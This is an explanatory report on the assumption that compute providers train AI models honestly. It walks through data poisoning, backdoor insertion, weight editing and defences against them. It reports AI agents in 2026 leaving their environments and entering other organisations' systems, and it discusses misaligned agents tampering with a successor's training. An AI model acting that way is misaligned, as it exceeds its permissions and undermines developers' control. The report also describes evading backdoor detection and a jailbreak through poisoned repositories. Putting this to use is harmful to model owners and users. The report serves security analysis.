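# The trusted compute provider assumption in threat models for AI training

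## Who does what in a training run, and what a threat model is

The trusted compute provider assumption is that whoever operates the machines in an AI training run carries out the training as instructed, and does not alter, copy or withhold what passes through those machines. Much of the research on attacks against training makes this assumption, often without stating it. The assumption would matter little if every organisation trained models on its own hardware, but accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks) are expensive and take skill to run. According to *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), organisations in fields such as healthcare and finance usually deal with this by adapting an existing open model to their own data, and may pay an outside provider to do the computing.

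Suppose a firm wants a language model for its own line of work. It downloads an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the weights. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs. The firm rents a cluster, a set of machines joined by a fast network, and uploads the model and its own documents. It orders 10,000 updates of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, with a checkpoint every 100 updates. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and anything else the software needs to resume from that point. Some days later, the firm downloads a file of weights.

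The firm knows what it sent, and it can confirm that the returned file has the right size, that the weights differ from the ones the firm uploaded, and that the model now does better on the firm's test questions. A run of 10,000 faithful updates would produce all of these results, but so might a run of 6,000, or a run that mixed in documents the firm has never seen. The logs and checkpoints also come from the provider.

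*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a visibility gap. The client supplies data and settings but has no independent evidence linking the delivered model to the computation behind it. The paper mostly studies a harder case, in which the model is proprietary and the client never receives the weights. The firm here does receive them, so it can at least examine the file.

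### The roles and the pipeline

Five parties have a hand in the job.

- The data supplier collects or writes the training examples. For the firm's own documents this is the firm; for anything it bought or scraped from the web, it is somebody else.
- The model owner specifies the run and wants the resulting model. This is the firm again, and it is also the defender.
- The compute provider operates the cluster.
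- The chip maker designs the accelerators and writes their firmware, the low-level software that ships with the chip.
- The user puts questions to the finished model and acts on the answers.

The developer of the open-weight model stands further upstream, as the source of the starting weights.

The firm gathers and cleans its data, picks the starting model, writes a training script and a settings file, and uploads everything. The provider's machines load the model, draw examples from the data, and compute one update after another. Every 100 updates, they write a checkpoint to the provider's storage. After the last update, the firm downloads the final weights, tests them and puts the model in front of its users. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, recommends that developers check the integrity of training, test and validation data, model parameters,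 source code and compiled programs. In the firm's case, most of these are on machines that it does not administer.

*Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) names four actors: cloud platforms, providers of the model design, hardware manufacturers and users. Each is either trusted or not, which gives 16 combinations. Excluding the one in which everyone is trusted leaves the paper's 15 possible threat models. The same count for the five roles above gives 31. These counts are crude because an untrusted provider might be able to do a great deal or very little, and a usable threat model has to specify which.

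### One training update

Training consists of many small corrections to the weights. A single correction is a function:

(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(θₜ, sₜ, dₜ, rₜ; h)

The subscript t counts the updates done so far, from 0 at the start to 10,000 at the end of the firm's run. The symbols have these meanings:

- θ (theta) is the weights.
- s is the optimiser state. The optimiser is the rule that turns an error signal into changes of the weights, and most optimisers keep some memory of earlier updates. AdamW, a common choice, keeps two running averages for each weight it trains, so in full fine-tuning s holds about twice as many numbers as θ.
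- d is the data batch, the small group of examples used in this update.
- r is the randomness, for instance which units of the network the software briefly switches off in a technique called dropout. A seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, normally fixes these choices.
- h is the settings, such as the learning rate (how large a step each correction takes) and the precision of the arithmetic.
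- f is the update code itself.

Inside f, the software runs the batch through the model and computes the loss, which measures how far the output is from the wanted text. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction and strength with which a small change would alter the loss. The optimiser uses the gradient, s and h to adjust the weights. Jin and colleagues write the optimiser's step as a separate function that takes the gradient as an input, while *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses the shorter f(θ, s, d), which does not list randomness and settings as inputs.

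For example, suppose the model has a single weight, 0.50, and the optimiser keeps no memory. If the batch gives a gradient of 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48. A different batch might have given a gradient of −0.1 and a new weight of 0.51. Both results look plausible, so one has to do the calculation from the actual inputs to tell which is correct.

The output of each update is the input of the next, so a change made at update 3,417 can affect everything after it. The firm chose the starting weights θ₀, the data, the settings, the seed and the code, and it receives the final weights θ₁₀₀₀₀. The run passes through 9,999 intermediate states between θ₀ and θ₁₀₀₀₀, and the provider saved 99 of them.

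Liu and Sharma write f for the update the trainer declared and f̃ for the update the machines actually executed. A step is invalid when the recorded new state differs from what f gives for the recorded inputs. On real hardware this comparison needs some tolerance, because rounding and the order of additions can slightly change the result of an honest computation. Su and colleagues therefore define honest training as a set of possible runs that all follow the declared procedure but differ in their last digits.

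### What a threat model lists

A threat model is a written statement of what a defender wants to protect (the assets) and against whom (the adversary). It describes what the adversary can do, what it knows, and what it wants. It also states what the defender relies on without checking and which attacks are out of scope. A security claim means little without a threat model, since almost any system is secure against an adversary that cannot do much.

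Three properties of the assets come up repeatedly. For the firm's job, integrity means that the returned weights are the result of the declared training. Confidentiality means that nobody without permission reads or copies the firm's data or the new weights. Availability means that the run finishes and the file arrives when the firm needs it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same division, but it uses the term "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", the usual term in computer security. It also defines an integrity violation by the system's behaviour, as forcing the system to misperform and produce the outputs an adversary wants. Under that definition, a provider that skips a tenth of the updates but returns a model of normal quality may not have violated integrity.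 The definition used here refers to the training process because that provider still hasn't delivered what the firm ordered.

In security, a component is trusted if its failure can break the system's security, and trustworthy if there is good reason to think it will not fail. The word "trusted" causes confusion because in ordinary speech a trusted person is one who has earned trust. A courier carrying the only copy of a contract is trusted in the security sense even if he is a thief. Calling the compute provider trusted therefore means that the firm's security depends on the provider, not that the provider is honest or competent.

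The trusted computing base for a claim is all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for the claim to hold. If the firm takes no precautions, the base for the claim "these weights came from my data and my script" includes the accelerators and their firmware, the operating system, the training software, the provider's storage, and every provider employee with administrator rights.

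Published threat models draw the boundary of trust in very different places. *Mithridates* (2023), which studies how training pipelines can resist hidden behaviour, lets the attacker control part of the training data but excludes attacks on the training infrastructure. It assumes that training takes place in a trusted environment, which may be the owner's premises or a trusted third-party service. *Citadel* (2021), a system for joint training by several parties, assumes that neither the data owners nor the model owner trust the cloud, and treats anyone with access to the cloud's operating system as a possible attacker. Its trusted computing base is smaller, but still includes standard machine-learning software and Intel's SGX, which isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine. Participants must also trust the service that vouches for SGX through remote attestation (signed statements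 about which software the hardware has loaded). *Citadel* excludes denial of service, leaks through side effects such as timing, and the restoring of old saved states, on the ground that other mechanisms deal with them.

Su and colleagues give an unusually explicit threat model. They treat the provider as the adversary and assume it controls the hardware, the low-level code and the data. They list six assumptions, including that most members of an auditing committee are honest and that the provider cannot predict which parts of the run the committee will check. They exclude attacks aimed directly at the optimiser state, and their protocol does not keep data private when a dispute opens part of the run to inspection.

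*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, holds that a single organisation training on data it trusts generally faces no immediate privacy or integrity concern. That is a reasonable starting point for an organisation that uses its own machines. The firm in the example may trust its data just as much, but all 10,000 of its updates run on somebody else's computers.

### Poisoning, backdoors and two levels of adversary

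Poisoning means corrupting training data or updates so that the resulting model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. Some poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, which ordinary accuracy tests usually detect. Other poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs.

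A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. BadNets (2017), the first published example of backdoor poisoning, added a small patch of altered pixels to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. The classifier learned to assign any picture with the patch to the attacker's class. In the firm's language model, the trigger could be an odd phrase in a customer's letter. The model would answer normally without the phrase, which the firm's test questions are unlikely to contain.

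How the attacker inserts the backdoor depends on what the attacker controls. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two levels of control. A dataset-level adversary, such as someone who plants documents on a website that the firm later scrapes, can change only the training data. In the formula, it influences d, while f, r and h remain as the model owner set them. A training-level adversary, such as a dishonest compute provider, can change anything in the procedure, including the data, the code, the settings and the weights.

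A malicious provider has much more control over training than a dataset-level adversary. When a dataset-level adversary poisons the firm's documents, the firm has the poisoned documents and can search for them. A provider can train on any number of poisoned examples that it never shows to anyone, while the firm's own copy of the data stays clean. Jia and colleagues point out that BadNets already considered an attacker with this much control, and that few defences proposed since then have addressed one. Their own threat model excludes backdoors built into the model's architecture or into the underlying software and hardware.

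### Hashes and commitments

Much of the work on untrusted providers relies on cryptographic hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a different one, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash. If the firm hashes its dataset before uploading it, it can later check whether a given copy is identical by comparing hashes.

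A commitment uses such a fingerprint to fix a choice in advance. For example, the provider publishes a checkpoint's fingerprint on Monday and hands over the checkpoint on Friday. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint to check whether the provider swapped the file in between. A plain hash is enough to bind the provider, but an outsider could guess a short or predictable file and test the guess against the hash. To keep the content secret, the provider mixes in a random number before hashing. One commitment can also cover many files. In a Merkle tree, the provider hashes each file, then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until one value remains. It can later open one checkpoint out of a hundred without handing over the rest.

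A commitment works because of when it is made. In the protocol of Su and colleagues, the provider commits to its checkpoints before anyone draws the random numbers that determine which parts the auditors examine, so it cannot repair only those parts.

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since somebody computed the fingerprint, but not that the file was produced correctly. Jin and colleagues call the first property stored data integrity and the second computational correctness, and treat the first as a precondition for checking the second. A provider that skipped half of the firm's 10,000 updates could still commit to 100 checkpoints, and every hash would match.

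## What the assumption says and which attacks it leaves out

A firm that trusts its compute provider relies on several promises, and the provider can keep some while breaking others. It might run all 10,000 updates correctly but sell a copy of the firm's documents, or keep the documents private but skip a third of the updates. The table below splits the assumption into six promises. Each row gives an attack that is left out if the promise is assumed to hold, and a familiar defence that can fail if the provider breaks it.

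| Promise | What the provider undertakes | Attack it removes | Defence that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | To train on the data the owner sent, in the agreed order | Adding poisoned examples, dropping or reordering others | Filtering and inspecting the training data |
| Update | To execute the declared update with the declared settings | Skipping updates, changing the loss or the learning rate | Training algorithms with certified resistance to poisoning |
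| Weights | To store and return the weights unaltered | Editing a checkpoint, swapping in another model | Signed checkpoints |
| Secrecy | To keep weights, data and code private | Copying the data or the model | Encryption of files in storage and in transit |
| Access | To keep out other customers and unauthorised staff | Theft or tampering by an intruder or employee | Permissions and access logs |
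| Uptime | To finish the run and deliver the files | Withholding the service or the results | Restarting from a saved checkpoint |

### How familiar defences rely on the provider

Developers commonly filter web text before they train on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much poison gets through when an attacker posts comments on other people's web pages, hoping that a developer will later scrape them. Of 181,857 sampled pages, 3.4% had comment sections. In a simulation, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempted comment reaches the training data.

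The filters therefore stopped about 19 in 20 of the poisoned pages that reached them, but they barely distinguished these from pages with ordinary comments, which passed at a similar rate of 7.2%. Filtering doesn't help if the provider adds examples afterwards. Jin and colleagues describe a malicious employee at the provider who puts poisoned examples into the training set and deletes them after training, so that an auditor who later inspected the stored dataset would find nothing wrong.

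The order of the data matters too. Jia and colleagues note that in the extreme case an attacker can create a backdoor just by reordering clean examples. A matching hash of the firm's dataset would not rule this out.

Certified defences against poisoning mathematically guarantee that a limited amount of poisoned data can change the resulting model only so far, but they depend on the update promise. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), the adversary knows the training data, the settings and every weight at every step, and can alter or replace up to n training examples, but cannot change the training procedure. The analysis also assumes that the examples fall into the same batches before and after the poisoning. If a provider runs different code, the guarantee still holds for the declared run, but the firm receives a model from a different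 run. Jia and colleagues conclude that certified training algorithms cannot stop a malicious trainer from inserting a backdoor.

A signed checkpoint is one whose hash somebody has signed with a private cryptographic key, so that others can confirm who vouched for the file and that it has not changed since. As Jin and colleagues point out, the customer of an ordinary storage service can hash a file before uploading it. In outsourced training, the provider computes the hash, because the checkpoint does not exist until its machines produce it. A provider could therefore edit the weights before signing them, and the signature would still be valid.

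The firm can't easily avoid relying on the provider's promise of secrecy, because ordinary accelerators compute on unencrypted data. Encryption protects the firm's documents on the network and on disk, but the provider's machines have to decrypt them before training. Secrecy also affects how well filters work. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden modifications of AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe that attackers with inside access can study a developer's filters and write poisoned data that gets past them.

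An honest provider can break the access promise through carelessness. Khalid and colleagues treat untrusted and trusted cloud providers separately, because even with a trusted one, another customer might intercept the traffic and steal the trained network or interfere with the training. Access logs are of limited use against the provider because its own administrators maintain them.

Breaking one promise can also undermine another. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) considers an adversary who cannot copy a victim's private training records but can change the loss function and add training examples. The adversary shapes the model so that ordinary queries extract the private records once it is in service. A provider that sealed off its storage completely could therefore still leak the firm's documents through the trained model.

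### What one administrator adds

Threat models often combine trust in the provider with the assumption that the pipeline is centralised, meaning that one party administers all the machines and can see the whole state of the run. That party can install the same software on every machine, compare outputs between machines, monitor the loss, and return to an earlier checkpoint when something looks wrong.

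In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few layers of the model and passes its results to the machine with the next layers. An administrator of a single cluster can inspect this traffic without adding a trusted intermediary. When the machines have different owners, current frameworks let workers exchange these intermediate results without any verification, according to *SENTINEL* (2026). *SENTINEL* proposes placing trusted verifier nodes between the stages and routing all communication through them. It also assumes that fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious, and that honest workers hold the first and last layers.

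Centralisation does not make the administrator trustworthy, however. The firm's rented cluster is fully centralised, but it is the provider who sees the whole run. The provider can use that view to find a failing chip or an intruder, while the firm sees only what the provider passes on. A sole administrator can also change the code, weights and logs to match one another, and no second operator has a record that would contradict them.

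### Where published threat models draw the line

Graf and colleagues assume that all six promises hold. Their attacker is an ordinary web user who has no access to the training code, infrastructure, data or weights but can test comments against publicly released filters. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a paper on backdoors in image classifiers, limits its attacker in the same way. The attacker can alter part of a public dataset but has no control over the training procedure, the network's architecture or the finished model.

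Whether a threat model trusts the compute provider largely determines how hard an attack looks. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. If 0.13% of an outside attacker's comments ended up in the training data, placing 250 of them would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Even this may be too few, because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments), whereas the comments averaged 37.5 words. A dishonest provider could copy the 250 documents into the dataset.

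*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) treats the entire platform as untrusted, including its operating system and administrators. Its system lets a customer train a model on a commercial service without revealing the training data to the service. The provider's code designs the model, but this code runs in a sandbox that restricts what it can send out. The sandbox runs in an enclave, the isolated memory that SGX provides. The customer has to trust the chip, the attestation service, the sandbox and a standard machine-learning toolkit.

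In return, the customer gets secrecy for its data, but no assurance that the update promise will be kept. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the provider can skip the training or train an inaccurate model. They exclude this as denial of service and assume that the customer will test the model on data held back from training. *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms* (2020), a survey, reports that most approaches to private training treat the cloud as honest but curious, meaning that it follows instructions while trying to learn what it can, and assume that the data and the model are intact at the end of training.

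*Citadel* extends secrecy to the model. The model owner wants to hide its weights and training method from the data owners, who want to hide their data from the model owner and from one another. *Citadel* assumes that all of them are honest but curious, so its threat model covers a participant who tries to learn the others' secrets but not one who sabotages the joint model.

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) sets a much stricter standard of integrity. It defines training integrity as producing a final model that is bitwise equivalent to the one the owner would have obtained without the attacker. The paper describes trusted-execution features that researchers at Microsoft and the chip maker Graphcore added to an AI accelerator. The assumed adversary controls all the software on the host computer, has physical access to it, and controls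 the manufacturing and assembly of the device once the chip design is final.

This definition combines the data, update and weights promises. Skipping an update, reordering a batch or editing a checkpoint would almost certainly change at least one bit of the result, which violates the definition whether or not the change did any harm. The definition requires an honest run to have only one possible result. This suits Graphcore's chip, because a compiler fixes the flow of data and instructions in advance. On a cluster without this property, the definition would have to allow some variation in the result.

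Bitwise integrity also offers no protection when the requested training job is itself compromised. Vaswani and colleagues trust the training script, the machine-learning framework and the compiler, and they leave each party responsible for the data it supplies. If the firm's documents were already poisoned when it uploaded them, the chip would train on them as specified, and the backdoored model would still meet the definition of bitwise integrity.

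Jin and colleagues make the provider the adversary. It controls everything outside a trusted execution environment and knows exactly how the auditing works. They want the client to be able to check that training followed the contracted dataset, starting model and settings, so they replace the promises about data, updates and weights with evidence. The client still relies on the provider's promise to keep its data secret, because it hands over the dataset and the main training runs on ordinary accelerators, where the provider can read the data.

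Hunt and colleagues offer only secrecy and Jin and colleagues offer only evidence of proper training, though both describe the cloud provider as untrusted. A firm with confidential medical records would need a different system from a firm worried about backdoors, and neither could tell which to choose from the phrase "untrusted cloud".

*Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording where models and datasets come from, likewise counts the training service among the threats. One of its examples is a provider that poisons the data while preparing it. The framework still assumes that the verifiers and transparency services are honest, so the firm would have to trust these additional parties without proof.

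Almost all threat models still trust the provider to keep the service running. Hunt and colleagues, Vaswani and colleagues and *Citadel* all exclude attacks on availability, and *Atlas* excludes denial of service at the network level. This is probably because customers can notice an outage without special tools. Enclaves and signatures also cannot force a provider to keep its machines on.

### Reasons for trusting the provider

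One reason researchers assume an honest provider is that it makes the problem tractable. A provider with unlimited control can return any file it likes to the firm, whatever has been proved about the training algorithm. Assuming the provider is honest lets researchers isolate the effect of the data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, varying the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and hardly at all on their share of the data. At 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the attacker could also have changed the learning rate or the weights, this relationship would have been much harder to see, and perhaps irrelevant.

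Another argument for the assumption is that an attacker is unlikely to get the necessary access. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* describes the access needed to alter the training process as "high (and potentially unrealistic)" outside federated learning, a method in which participants train on their own machines and send their updates to a common server. That seems fair for an organisation training on its own premises, where an outsider would have to break in or recruit an employee. It does not apply to the firm's rented cluster, because the provider already has this access and needs it to do the job.

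Contracts and reputation give the provider reasons to behave. Researchers who distrust the cloud also rely on such incentives. Hunt and colleagues assume that commercial services are not really interested in stealing their customers' data and would give up access to it to attract customers who care about privacy. Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives already address availability, since companies lose revenue and customers when their services go down.

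These incentives work best when the customer can see the failure, so reputation is a reasonable basis for trusting the uptime promise but a much weaker one for the update promise. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a customer pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and the provider makes one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the work. The resulting model passes rough checks, so the customer doesn't complain and the provider keeps the savings. A contract might entitle the customer to compensation, but the customer would first have to discover that work was missing and prove it.

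### Data poisoning and tampered weights

Banerjee and Aarne give another reason to focus on data. They rank poisoning the training data as the main way to compromise an advanced AI model, and give direct tampering with the weights a lower priority.

Anyone can try to poison pretraining data, because much of it comes from the public web. For example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that became training data for the model DeepSeek R1, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. An attacker working this way cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Poisoning post-training data, the smaller and mostly private sets that developers use to refine a model, generally requires inside access, but an insider can tailor the poison to the filters.

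They rank direct changes to the weights lower because they expect developers to detect them. Their examples are unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero and leaves conspicuous zeros in the file, and random noise, which makes the loss rise sharply. Developers routinely save checkpoints and record the validation loss (the loss on data held back from training) at each one, so they would notice a sudden jump.

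These two examples do not support such a general conclusion. Pruning and noise degrade a model, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage. They call hidden malicious behaviour subversion, and somebody who edits weights for that purpose would try to leave the model's ordinary performance intact. Jin and colleagues formulate this kind of edit as finding the smallest change to the weights that makes a trigger produce the attacker's output while the loss on clean inputs stays close to zero. There is no reason to expect a successful edit to contain an unusual number of zeros, and it would barely change the loss curve. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) added a backdoor to one section of a model during training and saw almost no effect on validation loss.

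Targeted edits can still leave traces. Jin and colleagues applied two published weight-editing backdoors to four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. When they recomputed the affected parts of the run, both attacks produced large deviations from the clean values. So Banerjee and Aarne may be right that tampering leaves a signature, but finding this one requires recomputing the right part of the run. Checking a loss curve takes much less work but could easily miss it.

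The defender needs accurate records to detect even crude tampering. A developer that keeps its own checkpoints and loss measurements can compare a suspicious file with them. The firm's provider writes both, so it could report a smooth loss curve whatever happened to the weights.

Banerjee and Aarne do worry about one attack on the weights, the model swap, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. They recommend signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at each stage of development. This should work well against an intruder who replaces a file after an honest party has signed it, but not against a provider that holds the signing key. They also treat bugs planted in the training infrastructure as out of scope, though they call such attacks quite plausible.

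Banerjee and Aarne's ranking makes most sense for a developer whose own staff run the training and whose most likely attackers are outsiders, because an outsider can poison web data more easily than get into a cluster. They regard the need for inside access as the main obstacle to poisoning post-training data, but a dishonest compute provider already has that access and can choose whichever route the developer is least likely to check. Securing infrastructure is also one of the four approaches they recommend.

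### Backdoor defences after BadNets

The first research on backdoors assumed a dishonest trainer. *BadNets* (2017) describes a user who outsources the training of a neural network to a trainer they do not fully trust, then checks the accuracy of the returned model on held-out data. The trainer may add examples with labels of its choice and change settings such as the learning rate and the batch size. The attack succeeds if the model passes the accuracy check and misbehaves on inputs that contain the trigger. Hunt and colleagues later left the same check to the customer.

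Most of the defences that followed address a weaker attacker, and Jia and colleagues show in their review that this is an important limitation. Some methods look for poisoned examples by comparing the model's internal representations of them with those of clean examples. These methods need the dataset that the machines actually trained on, which the client cannot rely on the provider to hand over. Others try to remove any backdoor without first checking whether there is one, which often makes the model worse and tends to require some knowledge of the attack.

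The remaining methods need only the finished model and a few correctly labelled examples. The firm could use these, since it has the weights, but they rely on assumptions about what a backdoor looks like, for instance that the trigger is small. Jia and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, the most commonly studied of these methods, against a provider that controls the training. The provider could evade it just by lowering the learning rate while training on the poisoned data.

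## Who could break the assumption in practice

Jia and colleagues describe the malicious trainer as a single adversary who controls everything, but a real compute provider is a company with employees, other customers (tenants) and a government that can give it orders. Any of these could break some of the six promises while everyone else at the provider keeps them.

| Party | Example | Promises it could break |
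|---|---|---|
| The company | Management bills for 10,000 updates and runs 6,000 | All six |
| An employee | An administrator edits a checkpoint | Those that the employee's access rights cover |
| An intruder | A hacker logs in with a stolen password | Those that the stolen account covers |
| Another tenant | A customer on the same network reads the firm's traffic | Mainly secrecy and access |
| A government | A ministry orders the provider to hand over files or cut off a customer | Mainly secrecy and uptime |
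| An AI agent | A program that maintains the cluster rewrites a training script | Those that its permissions cover |

### Motives and deterrents

Banerjee and Aarne list four kinds of attacker who might secretly corrupt an advanced AI model: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. They focus mainly on attacks against an AI developer, and their list doesn't include a provider that cheats its own customers. They rank criminals who want money low, because corrupting a model pays badly compared with ransomware or stealing the weights. That seems right for outsiders, but a dishonest provider saves money on every update it skips and doesn't have to break into anything. The company's main deterrent is the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, which arises only if someone notices the cheating.

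Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely attackers. Employees already know where the monitoring is weak, and one might work for a foreign intelligence service, act on political conviction or resent the employer. The main deterrent is prosecution, but United States law may not cover every case. The Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers employees who use their legitimate access to corrupt a model.

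Some work on AI developers treats executives as a greater concern than ordinary administrators, because senior people can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. This reasoning applies just as well to a compute provider. A provider can restrain ordinary administrators by requiring a second person to approve changes. A customer can ask for such a rule in its contract, but it can't see from outside whether the provider's staff follow it.

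Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely intruders. Nation-states have large budgets, can recruit insiders, and hold zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. But if investigators trace an attack to a state, it faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation. Zero-days are also scarce, so a state may not want to use one on a minor target. The firm's fine-tuned model probably doesn't justify using one, but a leading developer's next model might. Terrorist groups have less money and skill, and Banerjee and Aarne expect them to stick to crude poisoning of public data, which doesn't require access to a provider.

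Another tenant starts with no rights over the firm's machines and has to find a weakness in the barriers between customers. The provider knows who its tenants are, which should discourage most of them from attacking. A customer can largely remove this risk by renting an entire data centre, but few can afford to.

A government with legal power over the provider doesn't need to hack anything, so it has less to fear from exposure than a foreign intelligence service does. Courts may restrain it, and so may the prospect of its own cloud industry losing foreign customers. Governments already put pressure on AI companies and could do the same to a compute provider. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*, Anthropic withdrew its strongest Claude models when the Trump administration threatened to bar foreigners from using them.

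Banerjee and Aarne also worry that a misaligned AI agent, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, might tamper with the training of its successor. They judged that the models of the time probably could not do this, but expected that to change. In 2026, AI agents left their assigned environments, among them four Anthropic models that, according to Ajker Patrika's *জৈব অস্ত্র থেকে ব্ল্যাকমেল*, got into other organisations' systems. Prosecution and lost business do not deter a program, so the provider has to limit its permissions and monitor what it does.

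### Developers that rent from their rivals

Even the largest AI developers train and run models on other companies' machines. Anthropic published a prospectus for investors in October 2026, before its stock-market listing. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company buys computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The first three are also its investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that these three could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business. The first risk concerns the uptime promise. The second is a risk to secrecy, although the warning is about business plans and computing needs, not stolen weights.

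SpaceX is a competitor too, since it owns the former xAI, which develops the Grok models. In May 2026, it agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. The companies soon extended the deal to a second site, Colossus 2, and later changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, compares the versions of the deal that each company filed with the US securities regulator. The table shows them beside the agreement that Axios reports between SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that develops open models.

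| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity | $150 million |
| Term | To May 2029 | Into 2029 | Through 2029 |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another | After three months |
| Notice period, for either party | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

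Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion under its October terms with SpaceX, but the total could be lower because either company may leave early. By contrast, most of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft can be cancelled only if one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

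Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that the company reserves the right to reclaim the compute if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, remarks that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, points out that the official announcement did not mention such a right and that it is unclear whether the contract does. The right would matter most during the first months, when neither side can cancel, because from early 2027 SpaceX can end the agreements on 90 days' notice anyway.

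SpaceX also has commercial reasons to keep Anthropic satisfied. In the third quarter of 2026, 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue came from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. But SpaceX told the regulator in a June letter, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers if the agreements ended, because such computing power was scarce. Losing Anthropic would hurt SpaceX less if other customers were waiting for the same chips.

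The Colossus 1 agreement does not prove that Anthropic trains models there. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic uses the site for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. The report draws partly on an analysis by a South Korean investment bank. Colossus 1 mixes three generations of chips, and in training the faster ones must wait for the slower ones at every step. Inference needs much less coordination between chips. An inference provider could still copy or swap the weights, but it has no training updates to skip.

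Reflection's agreement is a clearer case of training on a competitor's machines, since Axios reports that it gives the start-up more computing power to train its models. If Reflection publishes its weights as planned, a provider would gain little by copying them. Tampering would be more serious, because everyone who downloaded the model would receive the altered version.

SpaceX also trains its own models at Colossus 2. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* notes that SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that it is difficult to balance its own needs, such as training Grok 5 there, against Anthropic's. According to the same prospectus, Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, models and related data. Ownership gives Anthropic a legal claim if somebody copies its weights, but does not help it detect the copying.

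These deals show that developers depend on a rival. They are no evidence that SpaceX or any other provider has misused its position.

Anthropic plans to reduce its dependence on competitors by leasing its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners will provide the buildings and power and manage the sites. These partners may have less reason than a rival to steal a model, but their staff will still work next to the machines.

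### Faulty chips

The update promise can also fail when everyone involved is honest, because a chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error. This is called silent data corruption. In large training runs, the usual cause is a hidden defect that produces errors only under certain conditions or after long use, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025).

With a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the single weight of 0.50 from the earlier example should become 0.48. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one bit of the gradient turns 0.2 into 0.8, and the new weight becomes 0.42. Flipping a different bit instead turns the gradient into a number with 38 digits, which makes the weight useless after one update. The second error is hard to miss, but the first looks like an ordinary update.

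*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* examined how such faults affect the calculations inside parts of the model, the gradients in a single update, and the model's quality over a period of training. Wrong values inside the model were generally infrequent, but some differed from the correct ones by large factors.

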